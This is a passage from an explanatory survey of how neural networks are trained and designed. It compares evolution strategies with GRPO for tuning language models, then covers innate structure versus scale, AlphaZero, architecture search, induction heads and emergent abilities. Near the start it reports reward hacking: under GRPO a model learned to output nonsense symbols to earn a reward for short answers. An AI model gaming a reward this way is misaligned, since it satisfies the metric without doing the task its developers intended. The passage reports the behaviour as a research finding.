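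Another experiment rewarded a model for giving short answers. GRPO sometimes taught the model to output a few nonsense symbols, unless a strong enough penalty kept it close to the original model. ES didn't, even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because ES rewards a whole neighbourhood of perturbed models, so a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights gets little reward.

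A population of 30 was probably enough because only a few directions in weight space matter much when tuning a trained model. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Cutting the population from 64 to 16 lowered the training reward by 0.035 in a model with 0.5 billion weights, but by only 0.003 in one with 3 billion. If every weight mattered equally, the larger model's reward should have fallen more.

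### Replications

ES's large lead over GRPO did not survive the first replication. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the ES code from the original study with a different implementation of GRPO. Two models appear in both studies, with these accuracies on Countdown:

| Model and method | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues |
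|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GRPO | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ES | 37.3% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GRPO | 14.5% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ES | 16.8% | 15.2% |

On the Llama model, ES scored about the same in both studies, but GRPO scored more than twice as high in the replication as in the original. Weak GRPO runs therefore probably explain much of ES's lead in the original study, although the two studies may also have measured accuracy differently. Across four tasks and two models, GRPO beat ES in seven of eight comparisons, usually by about four points or less.

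Later tests were closer. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four separate tasks. After 300 rounds, ES led GRPO on all four by 1.5 to 5.2 points.

Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same number of FLOP and found that the winner depended on how they counted success. They tuned a 3-billion-weight Llama model on school maths problems and tested it on six benchmarks:

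| Version of the model | Correct on a single attempt | At least one correct in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| After GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| After ES | 45.9% | 80.4% |

GRPO tends to concentrate a model on fewer ways of answering, so further attempts add less. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also finds that ES preserves a wider range of solutions. That variety is useful when a computer can check many attempts and keep one that works, as in mathematics and programming. But ES didn't always improve single-attempt accuracy. In the largest model Ba and colleagues tested, with 7 billion weights, ES lowered the average from 60.1% to 59.6%, while GRPO raised it to 61.0%.

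### Random drift and forgetting

Abdi and colleagues also tested whether tuning damaged a model's existing abilities. ES had made nearly all its progress on Countdown after about 200 rounds, but as training continued, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, kept falling until it was about 10% below its best. The HellaSwag score stayed stable under GRPO.

Hoy and colleagues traced this kind of damage to the random part of each ES step. In directions that hardly affect the reward, the scores carry no information, so the weights take a random walk. If the learning rate is α, the model has *d* weights and the population is *N*, the walk after *T* rounds should have covered a distance of about

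√(α² × *d* × *T* / *N*)

Their settings were α = 0.00075, *d* ≈ 4 billion and *N* = 30. For 100 rounds, the formula gives 87, and they measured 87.28. For 400 rounds, spread over four tasks in sequence, it gives 173, and they measured 173.00. Nearly all the movement was therefore random drift. GRPO had moved the weights only 1.84 by then, yet had learned the tasks about as well.

Most of this drift is harmless, but some of it affects other abilities. Over the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. But scores on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 points under GRPO.

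Ba and colleagues argue that drift need not cause forgetting. Their ES models moved more than 40 times as far as their GRPO models but generally kept their scores on tasks outside the training set. They attribute Abdi and colleagues' earlier result to overfitting, since that study trained on only 200 examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, so overfitting could also explain their result, but nobody has varied the amount of data while keeping everything else fixed. A larger population would reduce the drift whatever the cause, but would require more computation per round.

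### Making large populations cheaper

*Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that standard evolution strategies (ES) already take many GPU-hours. Much of that time goes to moving numbers in and out of memory. If one layer of a network has a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, each perturbed copy needs its own table of 67 million random numbers. The chip uses each number only once before fetching the next, so it spends most of its time waiting for data.

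EGGROLL, the method that Sarkar and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the random table with two random lists, *a* and *b*, of 8,192 numbers each. Multiplying every entry of *a* by every entry of *b* produces a full table from only 16,384 random numbers. Mathematicians call such a table *rank one*. The chip never has to build it, because for a layer with weights *M* and input *u*,

perturbed output = *Mu* + σ × (*b* · *u*) × *a*

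The largest computation, multiplying by *M*, uses the same weights for every copy, so the chip can load them once for the whole population. Each copy adds only a small correction of its own. At large population sizes, this made training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights, and up to 91% as fast as running the model without training it.

Averaging thousands of perturbations gives an update that is much less restricted than any single one. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that rank-one perturbations increase the squared error of the gradient estimate by only 0.098% in a layer 4,096 wide, if the fitness is close to linear around the current weights. They also compared ES with backpropagation on blocks of 256 weights inside a language model. Averaged over 8,192 perturbations, the ES estimate had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the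 backpropagation gradient, where 1 means the directions are identical. This matches the *d*/*N* rule, under which ES needs thousands of trials to reach that accuracy for just 256 weights.

EGGROLL tests each perturbation twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi's later version, LOO-ROLL, tests it once and compares the score with the average of the other copies, which leaves time for more perturbations or more updates. On a model with 14 billion weights, LOO-ROLL completed about 523 updates in the 29 hours that EGGROLL took for 200, and accuracy on a set of competition maths problems rose from 44.7% to 52.8%. These results compare two forms of ES, starting from trained models, so they show that ES is improving but not that it has overtaken gradient methods.

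Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO on the same hardware for the same time. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-weight model reached 35% accuracy when tuned with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. They chose a recurrent model, which uses little memory per answer, so EGGROLL could run 1,024 answers at once on each chip while GRPO could run 64. On Qwen transformers, the two methods performed similarly. EGGROLL also tuned a 14-billion-weight model for which GRPO would have needed too much memory.

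### A language model trained without gradients

Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to train a language model from random weights. They designed the model to be unsuited to ordinary backpropagation. Its weights are all integers between −127 and 127, and it does all its calculations in integers, so its output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The model has six layers and about 4.9 million weights, and it learned to predict text one character at a time.

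EGGROLL used 16 passages of text and a population of up to 1,048,576 for each update. Its best run reached 3.40 bits per byte on new text, where lower is better and a uniform guess among the 256 possible bytes would score 8. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained with plain gradient descent on batches of the same size, reached 3.58. With a population of two, EGGROLL did much worse.

ES used far more computation than gradient descent. Each ES update takes one forward pass for each of the 1,048,576 copies, with 65,536 copies processing each passage. A gradient descent update takes 16 forward passes and 16 backward passes, about as much arithmetic as 48 forward passes. If a forward pass took the same arithmetic in both models, ES would use about 22,000 times as much per update. In practice it took around 180 times as many GPU-hours, presumably because integer arithmetic is faster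 and a batch of 16 leaves most of a GPU idle.

The comparison also changes both the architecture and the training method, and plain gradient descent is a weak way to train a transformer. Most developers use an optimizer such as Adam. Given 180 times the GPU-hours, the transformer could have been much larger or trained on far more text. Sarkar and colleagues present the result as a way to get more from limited data by using more computation. The result also shows that ES can train a small language model that backpropagation can't train directly, but it gives no reason to choose ES for a model that backpropagation can train.

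### Where evolutionary search is competitive

In these tests, ES competes with gradient methods at tuning models that gradient descent has already trained. Gradient methods have less of an advantage here than in pretraining, because GRPO, a gradient method, learns from a score for each answer, as ES does. In pretraining, the text supplies the correct answer for every word the model predicts.

ES is also useful where backpropagation can't calculate the slope of the score. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. The reward depended on both replies, and backpropagation can't connect the two conversations. On a measure of how well a model distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't, ES raised a 3-billion-weight model's score from 0.29 to 1.02,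 slightly above the 0.94 of OpenAI's GPT 5.2. Reinforcement learning can also use such rewards, so the case for ES is weaker here than for the integer model. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies EGGROLL to networks whose neurons either fire or stay silent, which also makes slopes hard to calculate.

The tuned language models are poor evidence for evolving intelligence from scratch, because ES started with abilities that the models had learned from human writing through gradient descent. The case would be stronger if ES trained a large language model from random weights as well as a well-tuned gradient method did with the same data and computation. Smaller experiments could also strengthen it by showing that the population needed to train from scratch grows much more slowly than the number of weights. So far, the evidence that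 larger models can use smaller populations comes only from models that were already trained.

ES could also lose its advantage in tuning. If a version of GRPO kept as wide a range of solutions as ES with the same compute, the main reasons left to tune with ES would be that it uses less memory and is easy to spread over many machines.

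## How much structure should engineers build in

The head-to-head experiments compared ways of setting a network's weights after people had chosen its architecture. Researchers disagree about how much of the design people should choose. Some want to build in machinery for understanding objects, causes and other minds. Others want to supply little more than a way to learn, and a few would let an automatic search choose the architecture too.

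### The case for innate machinery

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, thinks AI researchers pay too little attention to what animals know at birth. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a mind as the product of four things:

cognition = f(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing information, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A blank slate would have *r* and *k* at zero and *a* at almost zero, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. No system can have *a* at zero, because every learning algorithm has some inductive bias, and no algorithm is best for every problem. The disagreement is therefore about how much structure to build in and what kind.

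Marcus proposed ten candidates for innate structure, including representations of objects, a notion of cause, a sense of places and paths, and operations over variables, which are rules that apply to any value, as *x* + 1 applies to any number. In a debate in October 2017, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun replied that none of the ten had to be innate. But convolutional networks, LeCun's best-known work, build in knowledge, and in 1989 he had concluded that networks generalise better the more built-in knowledge they have.

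The video game *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, shows how much prior knowledge can help. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared a professional gamer, who had practised for about two hours, with DeepMind's Atari-playing network, which had played for 924 hours. The network scored less than a tenth as much. Improved versions later reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but one of them was still playing almost at random after two hours. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play and matched the professional after at most 20 minutes of practice. People can also switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, without learning the game again.

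Lake and colleagues attribute the difference partly to "start-up software", the knowledge people have from early in infancy. By about two months, babies expect objects to persist, to be solid and to move along continuous paths. Infants also understand that other people have goals. A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the human player had years of experience and the network started with none. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this was their point. They take no position on whether the start-up software is innate or learned, so *Frostbite* is evidence that prior knowledge helps, not that engineers should write it by hand. Language models now get much of their prior knowledge from text.

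### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. He argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that building in human knowledge always helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a general method that uses more computation. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models that did much more calculation beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.

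Sutton would build in only "meta-methods" that let a system discover the world's complexity on its own. He names space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries as things to leave out, which rules out much of Marcus's list.

Hand-written knowledge becomes a handicap only if it gets in the way of using more computation. If some piece of knowledge is worth ten times as much computing power, a rival without it would catch up with today's best system in about 17 months, because training computation is growing about fivefold a year. But if the knowledge is worth a factor of ten at every scale, engineers who keep it will stay ahead of rivals with the same budget. Sutton concedes that using knowledge and using more computation needn't conflict, but says that in practice they do, because knowledge complicates the method and researchers become attached to it.

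Language models are a hard case for the lesson. In a September 2025 interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, Sutton agreed that they exploit massive computation, but pointed out that they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he was still disappointed that the field had turned to human data after AlphaZero. In a talk that month, described in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026), he presented OaK, a design in which an agent sets its own subproblems and learns skills to solve them. He admitted that he couldn't build it yet.

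Sutton also told Patel that when networks generalise well, it is because "the researchers did it". Gradient descent finds a solution to the problems in the training data, and people adjust the system until it finds one that also works elsewhere. He therefore gives human designers the important job of choosing how a system learns, but leaves what it knows to experience. He called the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years of history that needn't apply to the next 70.

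### What AlphaZero started with

DeepMind's Go programs are the best-known test of hand-coded knowledge. AlphaGo learned partly from human games and used handwritten features. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights, learned only by playing itself, and easily beat the earlier versions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero.

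AlphaZero's network looks at a position and outputs two things: a probability *p* for each move, and a prediction *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A procedure called *Monte Carlo tree search* uses these to explore possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, and that it has rarely tried. How often it visits each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game this way, records the result *z*, and uses gradient descent to reduce

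(*z* − *v*)² − the sum of π × log *p* over all moves + a small penalty for large weights

The first term improves the network's predictions of who will win. The second trains it to guess immediately what the search took many steps to find. The improved network then makes the next search better.

After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against a leading program in each game:

| Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
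|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Elmo (shogi) | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaGo Zero after three days' training (Go) | 60 | – | 40 |

Stockfish judged positions with features that experts had written and tuned, such as pawn structure and king safety. It examined 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined only 80,000. The match shows that a program can play superb chess without any strategic advice from people. It doesn't show which method needs less computation, because the programs ran on different hardware and AlphaZero had used over 5,000 specialised chips in training. Stockfish's developers later replaced their hand-written evaluation with a trained network too, but kept many hand-written rules for deciding which moves to search.

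Silver and colleagues described AlphaZero as starting *tabula rasa*, with no knowledge beyond the rules. Marcus replied that DeepMind's programmers had built in a great deal of structure, including the rules, the board layout, tree search and convolutional layers, which recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. AlphaGo Zero also had a routine for exploiting the symmetries of a Go board. Marcus argued that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the tree search and game rules, which DeepMind's Atari system lacked. He assumed that the Atari system would have failed at Go, but had no test to cite.

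Some of the structure turned out to be unnecessary. AlphaZero didn't use the symmetry routine, even for Go, and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, although its training also differed in other ways. Convolution suits Go better than chess, where a pawn's options depend on its rank and a queen can cross the whole board in one move, yet AlphaZero mastered chess with the same network design. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero learned its own model of how moves affect each game, so its search no longer needed the rules. It matched AlphaZero at all three board games and also excelled at Atari games. Marcus had expected that a program that could play both board games and Atari games would probably need more innate machinery than a program for either kind alone.

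But MuZero kept the tree search, the part Marcus stressed most. Neither program was a general player. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), an AlphaZero network trained on shogi can't play Go well. Silver and colleagues had to train a separate network for each game, so only the learning method transferred.

### Convolution against data

Convolution is a good example of how built-in assumptions reduce the number of weights a network has to learn. For a black-and-white image of 224 by 224 pixels, a layer that connects every pixel to every point of an output the same size needs about 2.5 billion weights. A convolutional layer that slides one 3-by-3 filter across the image needs only nine. The designer has assumed that nearby pixels belong together and that an edge looks the same wherever it appears, so the network doesn't have to learn either fact in training.

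Vision transformers drop most of the assumptions about images that engineers build into convolutional networks. They cut an image into square patches and process them much as a language model processes words, so the model has to learn in training how the patches relate. Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, trained both kinds of network on datasets of different sizes. With about 1.3 million images, the transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, but with 300 million they scored higher. The built-in assumptions had made up for limited data and were unnecessary once there was enough.

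Later experiments gave different results with both small and large datasets. *Training Data-Efficient Image Transformers* (Touvron and colleagues, 2020) reported competitive results from 1.3 million images, largely by training on cropped, recoloured and blended copies of them. But this also builds in knowledge, since a person has decided that a recoloured cat is still a cat. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith and colleagues, 2023) reported that convolutional networks trained on about four billion images did about as well as vision transformers given similar computation.

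In vision, a good assumption helped a lot when data were scarce and did little harm when they were plentiful. Sutton notes that modern vision networks have discarded hand-written edge detectors but kept convolution. Convolution requires very few assumptions about what is in a picture, which may be why it has lasted.

### What a transformer's design supplies

Before transformers, most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, which keeps a separate list of numbers for each token and uses *attention* to update each list with information from the others.

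For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It multiplies one token's query by another's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for how relevant the other token is. It then turns the scores into shares that sum to one and adds up the tokens' values in those proportions. If a pronoun's scores for two earlier nouns are 2 and 0, the shares are 88% and 12%, so the pronoun takes most of its information from the first noun.

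The design provides a direct route between any two positions, the same weights at every position, and some way of marking word order. It also lets a computer process all the tokens of a training text at once. The network has to learn the rest in training, including which words are nouns, that pronouns refer to things, and what a query should look for. Attention can pass on whatever a position contains, which somewhat resembles the operations over variables on Marcus's list, but it has no built-in representation of objects, causes or other minds.

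Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much computation this design saves in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, comparing how much older and newer methods need to reach the same loss. They trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 20 or 30 million weights, then removed later refinements from the transformer, such as better ways of encoding word order. Most refinements saved less than a factor of two, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing LSTMs with transformers, would give a 21.7-fold saving, but all the changes together saved only 7.9-fold.

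The switch to transformers was different because its benefit grew with scale. At one level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and at a more demanding level it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the training runs of 2023:

| Change | Estimated saving in computation |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
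| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The switch accounts for 72% of the total, counted in orders of magnitude. But it would have saved much less if developers had not also spent far more on computation, so no one can split the credit cleanly between architecture and scale. The result partly reconciles Sutton with his critics. People designed the transformer, and it was so valuable because it made better use of extra computation.

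The 352-fold figure is shaky. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the work, calls the extrapolation heroic because it extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a small error in the LSTM trend would change the multiple, and that researchers have put far less effort into scaling LSTMs than transformers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were already scaling up. If computing power had stayed flat, they might have found methods that save more at small scale.

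Data could matter more than refinements to the architecture. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their oldest model, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so this doesn't contradict the large gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers. They also caution that careful selection of text probably helps small models most, and that much of the work on models went into keeping larger training runs stable, a benefit their measure leaves out.

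Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, reaches a similar conclusion but thinks changes to architectures and optimizers are starting to matter more. Better data also comes partly from design. In 2019 a standard training dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers were training separate classifiers to pick out useful text. They had largely stopped trying to build knowledge into the network and were taking more care in choosing its training data.

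### Letting a search choose the architecture

Clune favours an AI-generating algorithm, which would automate the design of architectures and learning algorithms. One reason to automate this work is that finding the right combination of building blocks by hand could take a very long time, because a block that works well with some others may fail with the rest.

Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, asks where such a search should begin. It could start with a simulated world in which even copying has to emerge, as in the soups of random bytes. At the other end is ordinary machine learning, where people design nearly everything except the weights. Starting earlier requires fewer assumptions and so fewer mistakes, but it takes more computation, much of it wasted on uninteresting behaviour. Hannun suggests choosing the starting point *S* that minimises

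*C*(*S*) + *T*(*S*)

where *C* is the complexity of the most advanced organism at that stage of evolution, which the designer would have to reproduce, and *T* is the time evolution then took to reach human intelligence. On Hannun's curve the best point is around the first large multicellular organisms. The complexity values are personal judgements, though, and the answer depends on how many years of evolution count as equal to one unit of complexity.

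Early experiments on architecture search were promising. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real and colleagues (2018) kept a population of 100 network designs. At each step they picked 25 at random, trained a mutated copy of the best one, and discarded the oldest design in the population. After about 20,000 designs, they had found one that, when enlarged, recognised images better than the best hand-designed networks. Clune cites this result as evidence that search is overtaking human designers.

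But people had done much of the designing before the search began. Every candidate was a stack of repeated modules, and evolution chose only how to wire each module from a short list of operations that already included convolutions. Nearly every design this allowed was good, so evolution had little left to find. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, drew designs at random from similarly limited options and matched or nearly matched the leading search methods. Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NAS Evaluation is Frustratingly Hard*, found that many search methods barely beat the average design available to them, and that the hand-made overall layout mattered more than the details the search chose.

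Evolution can improve a good human design. For *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), So, Liang and Le put the ordinary transformer into the starting population of an evolutionary search. The search found a variant that had 37.6% fewer weights than a large standard transformer and translated just as well. That saving is useful but small compared with the gain from inventing the transformer.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) built in much less structure. Evolution started with empty programs and built whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, such as multiplying two matrices. It rediscovered small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, which were already decades old, then added refinements that researchers also use. People still supplied matrices as a ready-made ingredient, divided each program into parts for setting up, predicting and learning, and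 scored the programs on image tasks simple enough to run many times.

Hannun reported in 2021 that practitioners had made little use of evolutionary methods to tune architectures. Most leading language models still use a transformer designed by people, although some newer searches use language models to propose architectural changes.

### When to seed the search

The best argument for building some design into a search is that it leaves far fewer combinations to try. Suppose an architecture is like the brain in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, with 20 yes-or-no decisions that must all be right before any of them helps. An engineer who gets ten right in advance leaves about a thousandth as many combinations. If getting only some decisions right also helped, the full search would be easier and design would save less, but a little design still cut a search for a self-replicator about fiftyfold.

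If an engineer settles ten design decisions before the search and one is wrong, the search will fail however long it runs. An engineer who is 95% sure of each decision has about a 60% chance of getting all ten right. Settling them in advance is still worthwhile, because the smaller search takes a thousandth of the effort and the engineer can widen it if it fails. It is a mistake only if the engineer never reconsiders the decisions, which is roughly what Sutton accuses AI researchers of doing.

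A softer approach is to supply a starting point that the search is free to abandon, as So and colleagues did with the transformer. Hannun favours this for evolution generally. The experimenter would provide working rules for copying, mutation and growth, then let those rules evolve too. Marcus similarly argues that a young ibex on a cliff can't safely learn to walk by falling, so it is born with the basics, which experience can still adjust. He sees evolution as a way of building in prior knowledge, not an alternative to it.

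Engineers also need to recognise when an assumption is holding them back, and small experiments may not reveal it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the transformer's advantage looks modest in small models, and that a design could even do worse than the alternatives at small scale but better at large scale. A search that tests thousands of small networks would discard such a design.

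## Abilities and faults that training produces without being designed

Whatever engineers leave out of a design, training has to supply. Researchers call the result *emergent*, but they use the word in three senses:

- *unprogrammed*: nobody wrote the behaviour into the system;
- *unpredicted*: nobody expected it before it appeared;
- *abrupt*: smaller models lack it, and it appears suddenly beyond a certain size.

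Training gave the straight-line model of fuel economy a negative weight for heaviness. Nobody programmed that, but anyone who knows cars could have predicted it. Training can fill gaps in a design as long as it produces useful behaviour that nobody programmed. If that behaviour is also unpredicted or appears abruptly, engineers will find it harder to know what they will get.

### How a network learns to copy a pattern

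*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) analysed 34 transformers during training and linked in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, to attention heads called *induction heads*. An attention head is one of several attention calculations that a transformer layer runs in parallel. An induction head completes repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, it makes B more likely the next time A appears.

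The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the model has just read "Mrs" again, and each word is one token:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" now records that "Mrs" came before.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, searches for positions with a record of "Mrs" and finds "Dursley".
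3. It copies "Dursley" to the current position, which raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next word.

Induction heads can repeat any pair of tokens from earlier in a text, including random pairs that never appeared together in training. They also cause mistakes. When Olsson and colleagues tested models on the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" once they had induction heads, because they predicted "Mrs Dursley", which had appeared earlier.

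Induction heads formed abruptly, after the models had trained on between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. This means the models typically ended up giving the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability they gave the correct 50th, up from less than 1.2 times.

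Models with only one layer never made this improvement in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each key could blend the current token with the previous one, which lets a single layer form induction heads that normally require two. With this change, one-layer models also improved, and deeper models improved earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved.

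Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, attribute the sudden formation of induction heads to three smaller circuits that have to work together. As a toy example, suppose the mechanism's benefit is the product of three weights, each starting at 0.01. The slope for any one weight is proportional to the product of the other two, which is 0.0001. By the time each weight has reached 0.5, that product is 0.25, or 2,500 times as large. Progress is therefore slow for a long time and then fast.

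*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer transformer simple enough to analyse mathematically. The paper proves that 19 numbers fully describe how the transformer's weights change during training, and finds that three of them make up the induction head. When only those three could change, the head formed at least as quickly. The time it takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples that time.

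Induction heads explain only part of in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, giving ten examples of the task in each prompt. Accuracy depended mainly on *function vector heads*, which compute a compact summary of the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads but keeping the best function vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues had instead measured the fall in loss over a long passage, which does depend more on induction heads.

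Many function vector heads started as induction heads and changed during training, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism makes the more complex function vector mechanism easier to learn. Similarly, in Avida, programs that performed the hardest function reused instructions from simpler functions. Lenski and colleagues had to reward those simpler functions separately, whereas predicting text already rewards simple copying because text repeats itself.

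### Rewarding results and leaving the method open

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment shows how much behaviour a very simple reward can produce. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put two teams of simulated agents in an area with boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a reward when no seeker could see them, and seekers earned one when they could see a hider. Agents could move the objects and lock them in place, but they earned no reward for doing so.

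The teams went through six phases of strategy. At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps far away before the search began. Baker and colleagues had expected this to be the last phase. But after about 380 million games, the seekers began climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes too.

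Nobody programmed any of this or predicted the last two phases. Each team's progress created a new problem for the other, as happened with parasites and hosts in Tierra. But the agents were discovering uses for boxes, ramps and a locking ability that people had given them.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a similarly simple reward to train a language model to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which began with an ordinary pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO, using rules that rewarded the model for a correct final answer, which a program could check, and for setting its reasoning apart from the answer. During training, R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it more often rechecked a step or tried another approach. Its single-attempt accuracy on a 2024 mathematics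 competition for high-school students rose from 15.6% to over 70%.

Some of these habits were already present in the base model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) found that even before any reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's base model sometimes stopped to reconsider its work. The paper also found that GRPO makes long wrong answers more likely because it divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the number of tokens. Each token in a 2,000-token wrong answer gets half the penalty of a token in a 1,000-token one. Part of the growth in length was therefore probably a side effect of this division, not a result of better thinking.

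*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared several models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base versions matched or beat them when both had many attempts. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64, so training may have raised the success rate on problems the base models could already solve without adding many new ones.

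There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities. *ProRL* (2025) reports that longer training on more varied tasks enabled a small model to solve some problems that its base model failed to solve no matter how many times it tried. In practice, the distinction between adding an ability and strengthening an existing one can disappear. If a base model would find a proof once in 10^20 attempts, nobody could observe that it had the ability, and training that raises the chance to one in ten has effectively produced a new one.

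### Whether abilities appear suddenly in larger models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The paper concludes that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If this is right, developers can't know what a larger model will be able to do until they train it.

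Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer.

A ten-token answer shows how this works. Suppose the model gets each token right with probability *p*, that errors are independent, and that the answer counts only if every token is right. The chance of a correct answer is *p*^10:

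| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Chance that the whole answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

Accuracy per token rises steadily, but the score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. If each answer is ten tokens long and every token must be right, a model with 50% accuracy per token has about a 91% chance of getting none of 100 questions right, and so appearing to have no ability.

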